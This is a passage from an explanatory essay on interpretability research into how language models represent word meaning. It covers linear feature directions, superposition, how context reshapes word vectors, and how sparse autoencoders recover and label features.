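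Park and his co-authors found directions of this kind for a variety of concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found directions for facts such as "part of Germany" in the middle layers of four newer models. They could often make a model place Paris in Germany by subtracting one direction and adding another, but these edits succeeded less often than reading the fact did.

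One reason to expect features to be directions is that most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* also shows that, in a simplified model, learning to predict the next token by gradient descent favours linear representations and tends to put independent concepts almost at right angles.

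A model's predictions, however, don't determine the angle between the gender direction and the English–French direction. Stretching and skewing all the output vectors changes this angle, but the predictions stay the same if the **λ** vectors undergo the compensating transformation. Park and his co-authors therefore chose a way of measuring angles that puts independent concepts at right angles. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this sort of orthogonality turns up practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't, which makes it weak evidence about how a model organises concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

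Whether a direction exists at all is less arbitrary. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them.

For a theory of word meaning, a stronger version of the hypothesis is more relevant, because it describes the whole vector instead of one concept at a time:

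**x** = z₁**a**₁ + z₂**a**₂ + … + zₘ**a**ₘ

Each **a** is the direction of a feature, and each z is how active that feature is. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that no z is negative and that at most K of them are above zero for any one text. This is close to Hinton's theory, except that each feature has a direction instead of a unit. The features can depend on the text in very complicated ways, since only the last step, from features to vector, has to be a sum.

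### Word senses as sums of directions

A version of this sum appeared in work on word embeddings years before anyone applied it to large language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word with several senses, such as "tie", when it gets only one vector. They argued that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that each sense would have had on its own:

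**v**(tie) ≈ α₁**v**(clothing) + α₂**v**(drawn match) + …

In one theory, a word's vector is roughly a transformed average of the vectors of the words around it. An average over all of a word's occurrences is also an average over its senses, weighted by how often each sense appears in the text. For example, suppose "jaguar" means the animal in 30% of its uses and the car in the rest. If "cat" is at (1, 0) and "car" is at (0, 1), "jaguar" should be near (0.3, 0.7).

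To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. They compared the predicted and actual vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was about 0.9 with ten made-up words and stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

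They also recovered senses from finished word embeddings. An algorithm looked for a fixed number of directions that could approximate each word's vector as a weighted sum of at most five of them. About 2,000 directions worked best, although the vectors had only 300 dimensions. The five for "spring" were close to words about times of year, car suspension, flowers, streams and weather. For "tie", four made sense, but the fifth was close to "operatic" and "soprano", apparently by mistake. When the algorithm had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20, it found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were right. Non-native speakers did about as well.

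These directions are mostly topics that words occur in, which are very different from properties such as furry. But they showed that a word embedding could contain many more usable directions than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied when a network would learn to store more features than dimensions. They call this superposition. Their toy model takes a list **f** of feature values, compresses it into fewer numbers with a table of weights W, and tries to rebuild it:

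**f**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**f** + **b**)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and **b** is a list of constants. The features were artificial. Each was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some were weighted more than others in the training error.

With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when every feature was always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

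A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Give the corners of the pentagon the names cat, violin, tax, glacier and goalkeeper, in that order, for topics that a text might be about. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) of 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If only "cat" is active, with strength 1, the five readings are

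1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The false readings are interference, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Lengthening every direction to 1.20 and subtracting 0.45 from every reading removes the other two and brings "cat" back to 1.

If "cat" and "tax" are both active, though, they partly cancel. Their readings fall to zero, while "violin", which lies between them, reads 0.45. The network would treat a text about taxing cats as slightly about violins and nothing else. This arrangement is only worthwhile if features are rarely active together. Two or more are active together in 8% of cases when each feature is active 10% of the time, but in 81% of cases when each is active half the time.

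The ReLU is essential too. Without it, the toy model never gained by storing more features than it had dimensions, because it could not remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. In the pentagon, with directions of length 1, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. Features in larger toy models also formed regular shapes, including triangles and tetrahedrons. The researchers suspected that some of this was "too elegant to be true" and partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

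### What sets the limit

Pentagons pack features tightly into very few dimensions, but there is much more room in thousands of dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, while the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d.

Random directions are a useful baseline. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. This is also the typical overlap between two random directions, because if we rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, their overlap is the other's first coordinate. The models that Sakata and colleagues tested have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

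Suppose 40 features are active at strength 1, and a reader checks some other feature that is inactive. Each active feature adds about 0.016 to the reading, or subtracts it. Because the signs are random, most of this cancels, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of active features:

noise ≈ √40 × 1/64 ≈ 0.10

If the reader counts anything above 0.5 as active, an error occurs only when the noise reaches about five times its typical size. If the noise follows a bell curve, that would happen about twice in ten million readings. In 512 dimensions, the typical noise would be √40/√512 ≈ 0.28, and nearly 4% of inactive features would look active. A model with a million features would then have around 37,000 false readings for every text, compared with less than one on average in 4,096 dimensions.

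The number of features active at once is the main limit on superposition. The total number of features doesn't appear in the formula for the noise, and it matters only because more features mean more chances of an error.

These figures describe typical cases. In an unlucky combination, all 40 overlaps could have the same sign, and the interference would be 40/64 ≈ 0.63. To keep interference small for every combination of k active features, each overlap has to be smaller than a fixed error divided by k. Overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so the number of dimensions d has to grow roughly as k². In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that, for a total of m features, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly as many are necessary. Because this number grows with the logarithm of m, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles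 it.

A more elaborate decoder, which searches for the combination of features that best explains a vector, needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The model can't do this search in one step. Garg and co-authors also showed that adding a threshold and an activation function to a simple weighted sum doesn't increase the number of features much.

Their paper also distinguishes the direction for reading a feature from the direction for writing it, as Park and his co-authors do, with "cat" and "happy" as the example. Suppose the writing direction is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which overlap a lot. A text with "cat" at 1 and "happy" at 0.5 then has the vector (1.3, 0.4). Reading "cat" along its writing direction gives 1.3, which is too high. Reading it along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because that direction has a product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction.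 To avoid interference, a feature's writing direction must be perpendicular to the other features' reading directions, but it may overlap with their writing directions. This can remove interference completely only when there are no more features than dimensions.

### When features occur together

All these calculations treat features as unrelated, but in real text they aren't. Where "pet" is active, "animal" and "furry" often are too. Elhage and colleagues had already found that their toy model put correlated features at right angles when there was room, close together when there wasn't, and merged them into one when there was even less.

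Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of Wikipedia and trained a network like the toy model to rebuild this list from a much shorter one. Each word was a feature, so they knew exactly which features were present. They found that interference could help. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so when both words were present, "December" added to the reading for "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled and didn't produce a false "Christmas".

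"Beatles" is a stronger case. The network could hardly recover the word when it was alone in the input, but did much better with real context. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its recovery. When those words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most of the false signal.

This is the same kind of compression that gave "cat" and "dog" a shared "animal" dimension. It becomes more common when dimensions are scarce or when training shrinks the weights, as Hinton's did. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires a direction of about full length for every word, so the squares of the weights add up to about 10,000. When words share patterns, the total can be as low as the number of dimensions, which was 200 in the smallest networks. A network can use both methods. With 800 dimensions, a weighted sum alone recovered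 the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

Correlations between features also make their arrangement less arbitrary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between the same features in small networks trained from different starting points. The correlation of these angles from one network to another was about 0.17 when the features were unrelated, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the features were correlated.

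The overlap between two directions is therefore a poor measure of interference by itself. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure interference by multiplying the overlap by how often both features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose all strengths are 1. If "purring" and "diesel" have a large overlap of 0.3 but occur together in only one text in a thousand, their interference is 0.0003. If "furry" and "pet" overlap by only 0.05 but occur together in a tenth of all texts, their interference is 0.005, more than sixteen times as much.

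The noise figure of 0.10 for 4,096 dimensions is therefore only a baseline for unrelated features. For the features of "cat", interference may be larger but mostly push readings in the correct direction, since "pet" and "animal" are evidence for "furry". In a text about a hairless cat, the same overlaps would wrongly raise the reading for "furry" unless the model had some way to correct it.

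## How does context change the features of a word?

A transformer can correct such an error because the vector for "cat" changes from layer to layer, and the change depends on the rest of the text. If "hairless" comes just before "cat", a layer can lower the reading for "furry". Leaving out some rescaling, each layer turns the vector **x**ᵢ at the i-th token into

**x**ᵢ′ = **x**ᵢ + **a**ᵢ + F(**x**ᵢ + **a**ᵢ)

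The first term is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The second is the attention output **a**ᵢ, which brings in information from other tokens. The third is the output of the feed-forward network F, which adds what the model has learned about the features now in the vector.

The attention output is a weighted sum over the token itself and the tokens before it:

**a**ᵢ = wᵢ₁V**x**₁ + wᵢ₂V**x**₂ + … + wᵢᵢV**x**ᵢ

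V is a table of weights that selects which information to pass on. The numbers w add up to 1 and depend on how well two tokens match. To find them, the model computes a query vector from **x**ᵢ and a key vector from each **x**ⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is large when their dot product is large. A real layer does all this many times in parallel with different weights. In a 2024 interview on the history of AI at Edinburgh, Galanos and Hinton discussed why this comparison matters. Perceptrons could not compute whether two inputs were the same, but a transformer computes the similarity of two vectors as a basic operation, which Hinton thinks makes neural networks much more powerful.

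### A toy lion

In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the lion is soft and harmless. The table traces four features of "lion" through one layer.

| | animal | toy | dangerous | soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word embedding | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| after attention | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| after the feed-forward network | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*Illustrative only: invented values, not measurements from a model.*

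Attention gives the token "toy" a weight of 0.8 and copies its toy feature into the vector for "lion". One unit in the feed-forward network then computes ReLU(animal + toy − 1), which is 0.8. The unit adds this amount to "soft" and subtracts it from "dangerous". A layer can only add to the residual stream, so it weakens a feature by adding a negative multiple of that feature's direction.

The unit responds only to the combination. Its output is ReLU(0 + 0.8 − 1) = 0 for a toy car, and it is also zero for a real lion. This is correct, because toy cars are usually hard and real lions are dangerous. If "toy" added the same vector to every noun, it would make cars soft too. In a real model, many units across several layers would probably contribute to this computation.

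In the models behind chatbots, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the vector at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector at "lion" is therefore exactly the same in "Edith got a lion for her birthday" as in "Edith got a lion for her zoo". The model may still represent the first lion as a toy, but only at "birthday" or later, so the features of a word in context are not always at the word itself.

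### One vector for two banks

"Bank" is a harder case because one embedding has to represent two unrelated meanings. If that embedding is a weighted sum of the word's senses, as Arora and colleagues found for other words, it starts with features of both a lender and a shore. The context then has to strengthen one set of features and weaken the other. Ohio State University's lecture notes *A Model of Ambiguity in Sentence Processing* use the same idea to model human readers. They link "bank" to the sum of a "lender" vector and a "shore" vector, and treat the choice between them as a later step.

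In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020) cite an estimate that about 7% of common English words have unrelated meanings, like those of "bank", and over 80% have several related senses. They worked mainly with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads in both directions, so "river" can affect the vector for "bank" even when it comes later. In one test, they took pairs of sentences that share a word and used only the similarity of the word's two vectors to decide whether it had the same sense in both. At BERT's best layer, this was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors do reflect the word's sense, but their overall similarity is a crude way to detect it.

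### Words in several pieces

So far each word has been a single token with its own word embedding, but many words are split into several tokens and have no embedding of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which LLaMA-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means north or east, so the model has to get the features of "northeastern" from somewhere other than the token embeddings.

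In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that LLaMA-2 normally reads as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last piece with every stored word embedding. By layer 15 of 32, the whole word's embedding was the closest in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced typos instead, the correctly spelled word's embedding was closest about 40% of the time.

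Words like "northeastern" have no stored embedding to compare with their vectors, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They took the vector at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For nearly 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

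Attention and the feed-forward network both contribute. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first token, and in later layers it does so up to 90% less. The outputs of some feed-forward networks resemble the whole word a few layers before the residual stream does. To test whether these outputs matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of other feed-forward outputs made little difference.

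The deletions also reduced the model's accuracy at naming the capitals of countries whose names were split into two pieces, from 88% to 41%. Random deletions reduced it to 74%. For these words, the knowledge that Hinton's theory places in a word's features seems to be partly in the feed-forward weights, and the model retrieves it once attention has gathered the pieces.

Feucht and colleagues found what may be a side effect of this. They trained probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the vector at that token's position. At the last token of a long word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers, even for the token itself. They suggest that the concept of *Star Wars* overwrites "Star" and "Wars". The information about the tokens may not be fully erased, because the model in the repetition test could still spell out whole words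 from such vectors, perhaps by using the word's identity. The drop is also an unreliable sign of a stored word. Of the sequences it picked out for LLaMA-2 in Wikipedia text, 45% were multi-token words or names, and it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in that text.

### From "abrasive lava" to "abrasive sandpaper"

These experiments identify words but don't show which of their properties change with context. The first studies of this used BERT and ratings from people. Turton and colleagues took 535 words that people had rated from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as colour, shape and how fearful something is. They averaged each word's vectors over 250 random sentences, then trained a small network for each layer to predict the ratings from these averages.

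At the best layer of the larger BERT, the predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 65% for the best word embeddings that ignore context. Shape was among the easiest properties, at around 80%, and slowness among the hardest, at around 30%. Most properties were easiest to predict in the later layers, but a smaller group, including several related to people (human, face, speech and body), was easiest to predict in the middle layers.

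Averaging over random sentences mixes the senses of a word, although the raters probably had one in mind. The ratings for "arm", for example, clearly describe a limb, not a weapon. When Turton and colleagues used ten hand-picked sentences that used each word in the right sense, and the best layer for each property, the figure rose from 69% to 74%.

A more direct test used 774 pairs such as "abrasive lava" and "abrasive sandpaper". People had rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly each adjective involves each of the five senses when it describes that object. "Abrasive" scored 4.81 for touch with sandpaper but only 2.37 with lava. BERT's vectors for the adjective in each pair predicted 73% of the variation in these ratings. Averaging an adjective's two vectors, which removes any difference between lava and sandpaper, reduced this to 61%. For taste alone, the drop was from 80% to 61%. Of the effects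 that have been measured, this is the closest to the toy lion example, though two words provide very little context.

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, applied the same approach to full sentences, using the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. Uses of "fire" about destruction stood out as unpleasant, fearful and sad. Uses about gunfire stood out for "weapon", "kill" and "loud", and those about cooking for "hot", "food" and "wood". Word order also affected the predicted features. The value of "measure" for "meals" was 0.18 in "They consumed an ugly five meals", compared with 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals". Linguists had already argued that the first construction treats the meals as a single quantity.

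They also tested words with two unrelated meanings, such as "hose", for which people had separately listed the properties of garden hoses and of leggings. The probe had seen neither list in training. It ranked more than 2,500 possible properties for each use of the word, and its average precision was 0.50, where 1 means it always put the listed properties first.

Probes of this kind can predict only the properties they were trained on. When the list of properties covered only concrete nouns, the most distinctive properties predicted for figurative "fire" included "has legs" and "is hard". Chronis and her co-authors acknowledge that they can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which from the probe. They also couldn't compare their results for whole sentences with human ratings of words in those sentences, because no such ratings existed.

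### How context moves a thousand words

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them left-to-right transformers released between 2023 and 2025. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: cat", and into five others, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of cat". They then subtracted each word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in each of the other prompts to see how the prompt had changed it.

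Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates the way words move in response to a prompt about the senses. The strongest pattern explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in the movements, whereas every word would move in the same direction if the prompt simply switched on a "sensory" feature. But their figures also imply substantial agreement. The typical angle between one word's movement and the average movement is about 38 to 50 degrees, while random directions would be about 90 degrees from it. A prompt therefore seems to have a general effect on all words plus an effect that depends on the word, as one would expect if feed-forward networks respond to combinations such as "toy" and "animal".

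The individual part of a word's movement is related to the word's properties. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec's space moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models for which the paper gives details. The movements of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. These effects are consistent but modest, and most of the differences between words remain unexplained.

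The pattern also carries over from one model to another. If "lion" moves much as "tiger" does and unlike "car" in one model, one can predict how "lion" moves in a second model by averaging the second model's movements for other words, with a large weight for "tiger" and a small one for "car". These predictions were clearly better than chance in all three models tested, but shuffling the weights made them useless. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had movements more like those of the largest Qwen2.5 model (r = 0.78). The link between this similarity and model size was much weaker (r = 0.31). Better training data might explain both the higher scores and the greater similarity.

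Hu and colleagues measured how word vectors moved but didn't translate those movements into properties, so their results can't show whether "cat" became furrier in the sensory prompt. They also used prompts to ask for an aspect of a word directly, which ordinary sentences rarely do. When a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors, although the work on split words suggests that the last token comes to represent the whole word.

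### Do the words of a sentence fit together?

Hinton compares words to hundred-dimensional Lego blocks that deform and interlock to create meaning, according to *How will AI change the world?*, Hg Capital's report on an event where he spoke. Each word begins with a rough shape, its initial features, and understanding a sentence means adjusting the shapes until they fit together. This requires no translation into an internal symbolic language. Hinton says that language models and people both understand in this way.

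The ratings of "abrasive" and the movements in 23 models are good evidence that words deform in context. Whether they deform *in order to fit* that context is harder to test, but one experiment by Chronis and colleagues comes close. They swapped the subject and object in 486 sentences, so that "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". The predicted values for properties such as "human", "body" and lifelike motion rose for words moved from object to subject and fell for words moved the other way. Subjects tend to be living things that act, so the features shifted towards what each word's new role usually requires.

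Nouns adapted only partly to the swapped sentences. A simple classifier given only the predicted properties could tell about 70% of the time whether a noun came from an original sentence or a swapped one. So in the swapped sentence where a head stuck out a chambermaid, the word "head" became more like a word for a person but kept some of the features of an ordinary head.

None of these experiments measured whether the vectors in a sentence become more compatible with one another from layer to layer, which is what "interlock" would mean. In a left-to-right model, the adjustment can't be fully mutual, so in "the bank was steep" the vector for "steep" can adapt to "bank" but not the reverse. BERT's vectors can adapt in both directions, so the swapped sentences test Hinton's image in a model that suits it better than the ones behind chatbots. The match between BERT's vectors and human ratings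 concerns only the resulting properties, which a human reader might arrive at by a different process.

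## How are a word's active features found, and is the list unique?

A probe can look only for properties that somebody chose in advance, which is why one assigned legs to figurative "fire". Researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the active features of "cat" without a list of candidates. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a language model's activations and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The most detailed early demonstration is *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

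### From an activation to a short list

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation **x** into a much longer list **f**, with one number for each feature:

**f** = ReLU(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Here **b** is a fixed vector, roughly a typical activation. Each row of W reads one feature, and the constants in **c** let the ReLU switch off weak readings. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a sum:

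**x**′ = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

The directions **d** all have length 1, and together they are the dictionary. Apart from the constant **b**, this is the same sum as in the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖**x** − **x**′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

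The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. With more features than dimensions, an SAE without a penalty could reconstruct an activation in countless ways, most of them with many active features. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

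For example, take an activation of only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary with "animal" at (1, 0), "vehicle" at (0, 1) and "jaguar" at (0.6, 0.8). (These numbers are invented, and **b** is zero.) Two different lists rebuild the activation exactly:

- animal 1.2 and vehicle 1.6
- jaguar 2

If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first list and 0.20 for the second, so training favours "jaguar". This preference comes entirely from the penalty, not from the activation itself.

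The encoder still has to produce the right list. Reading along the three dictionary directions would give 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Scaling the directions by these values and adding them would give (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as long as it should be. As with "cat" and "happy", the encoder can avoid this by reading a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it. In a trained SAE, Bricken and colleagues found that when features had similar dictionary directions, their encoder directions were further apart.

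The penalty also makes every strength slightly too low. Reducing "jaguar" from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Many newer SAEs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, kept 32 of 12,288 features for each sentence, and these accounted for 93% of the variation in the vectors. Their vectors represented whole sentences and came from a search model, so the figure may not apply to a residual stream.

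Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. When they replaced the feed-forward activations with that SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the feed-forward network provides. The largest dictionary, with a suitable penalty, raised this to 94.5%, which still leaves some of what the model uses missing from the list of features.

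The researchers chose the SAE over more powerful methods of recovering features partly because it is weaker. A much stronger method might find features that the model's own layers can't read.

They had also tried to avoid the problem by training models with very few active neurons, hoping that each neuron would represent one thing. This didn't work because a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose every text has one of four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines the next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds only to A, the model has to guess among three tokens for the other three-quarters of texts, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore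 favours the neuron with the mixed meaning, even though this model has no superposition.

### Naming the features

The features of a trained SAE have no labels. To name a feature, researchers collect texts in which it is active and look for what the texts have in common. Dictionaries are now so large that researchers usually use a language model to name the features.

In the 2023 study, Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from 49 examples, including some in which the feature was weak or inactive. In a new conversation, Claude used only that explanation to predict how active the feature would be at each token of about 60 other examples. These predictions were considerably better for features than for single neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which next tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared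 with 50% for guessing. One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

Including weak activations in the examples matters because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one in its strongest examples. Even good features are less specific when weakly active. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens at which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the feature is strongest and only 25% where it is barely active.

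A label can also make a feature look more unified than it is. One of Shin and Kim's features responds to "Ajax" whether the sentence is about the football club, a warship or the Greek hero, so it tracks the name rather than a meaning.

### "Growing" in *Moby-Dick*

Grindrod looked up the one-layer model's features at "growing" in "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth" and found that four had a noticeable effect.

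| Feature | Strength, as % of its own maximum |
|---|---|
| forms of "grow" | 45 |
| words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
| "-ing" endings | 12 |
| physical verbs, often about the body | 8 |

This list captures much of the word's role in the sentence, including the verb, its form, and the fact that the narrator is talking about himself. The automatic label for the last feature mentions physical effort, which hardly fits growing grim. But Grindrod checked the texts that activate the feature most and found phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", in which the verb goes with a part of the body. That fits the sentence better, because "mouth" comes after "growing". However, the model processes text from left to right, so the feature can't be a response to "mouth". It may reflect a prediction of what comes next, or the match may be a coincidence.

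The list gives much less information about what "growing" means. The strongest feature by far stands for little more than the word "grow" itself. No feature stands for change or for something happening gradually, and none indicates that the narrator is becoming grim rather than getting bigger. According to its label, the "grow" feature is stronger when the word is literal, so its 45% here might be a faint sign of the figurative use, but one example can't establish that.

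Grindrod chose this case because it is unusually clean. At most tokens, more features are active, and some are hard to interpret as part of the word's meaning.

### What is active on "cat"?

A larger model might have more informative features. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, covers Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that researchers still use a lot for this kind of work. The SAEs come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools whose introduction happens to use the phrase "I like cats" to explain what a feature is. (According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* page, a newer set for Gemma 3 followed in December 2025.)

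With dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer, Gemma 2 2B has a cat feature at each of several layers, including 1, 3, 12, 13 and 20. The one at layer 12 is active on 0.18% of tokens and mostly raises the probability of "cats", "Cat" and other spellings of the word, along with "feline".

The feature at layer 20 seems to respond partly to the animal and partly to the letters c-a-t. It promotes "Cats", "scratch" and "Meow", but the token it promotes most is "getCategory", a name from computer code. Neuronpedia's three automatic labels for it describe references to cats, the strings "Cat" or "cat", and "cat" followed by specific words.

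Like the "grow" feature, each of these features is mainly about one word. Neuronpedia lists a feature in the larger Gemma 2 9B that also promotes "Grow", "Growth" and "Growing", so the pattern isn't limited to a one-layer model. The cat feature is only a small part of the list, since the SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has about 82 active features at an average token. The others at a particular "cat" could include properties such as furry or domestic, but the existence of a cat feature isn't evidence that they do.

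Grindrod's random sample of 25 dictionary features from five layers of this model includes features for salt, roofs, air conditioning, sports injuries, the word "namespace" in code, and pilots' credentials. Hardly any of the sampled features look like general components that could make up the meaning of "cat".

Searching for features by their labels can also return the wrong ones. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, matched the labels of Gemma 2 2B's features to 1,448 everyday concepts, including many animals. Their search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. They warn that any such search is only as reliable as the automatic labels.

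The cat features at layers 3 and 12 also may not be the same feature. Gemma Scope has 78 separately trained SAEs for this model, three for each layer, and many of them probably learn the same features. Newer designs called cross-layer transcoders use one set of features for all layers, which removes this duplication.

### Bigger dictionaries give different lists

The researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary, and a word's list of active features depends on that choice. Bricken and colleagues noticed this with base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They call this *feature splitting*.

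Of the three features, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This difference helps with prediction because two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token with just one digit is unlikely to come before another digit. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, so a probe would not have found it.

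Other splits are harder to judge. A larger dictionary had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics and physics. This may be a side effect of the penalty, which is lower for one specific feature than for two general ones. But representing the combination could also help the model predict the next token. With one feature for "the" and another for physics, the model could only add their effects on the prediction, whereas a separate feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right.

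As a dictionary gets larger, some features split while others merge, so the larger dictionary's features don't fit neatly inside those of the smaller one. This counts against the suggestion that there is an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarizes as a small-scale map merges villages into a district. If that suggestion were right, the choice of dictionary size would be fairly harmless.

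*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem. Grindrod's example is a dictionary with one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both are active whenever "Lily" occurs. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, so the penalty applies to a total strength of 2. If the "Lily" direction turns to point halfway between the two, the "Lily" feature alone can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. This solution is better because its penalty is lower, as long as the general feature stays off when "Lily" occurs. The SAE then has a feature for "women's names except Lily", although its label will probably be "women's names".

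If the same happened with "animal" and "cat", the list for "cat" would contain no animal feature, even though the activation contained the animal direction. So a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

The third effect is *feature composition*. A small dictionary might have five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. A blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have six features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square", so a blue square activates only one. As in the "jaguar" example, this reduces the number of active features. Representing every combination takes more features in total, but a large dictionary has room for them. By giving combinations their own features, these SAEs undo the kind of composition that Olah described and that any feature theory of meaning needs.

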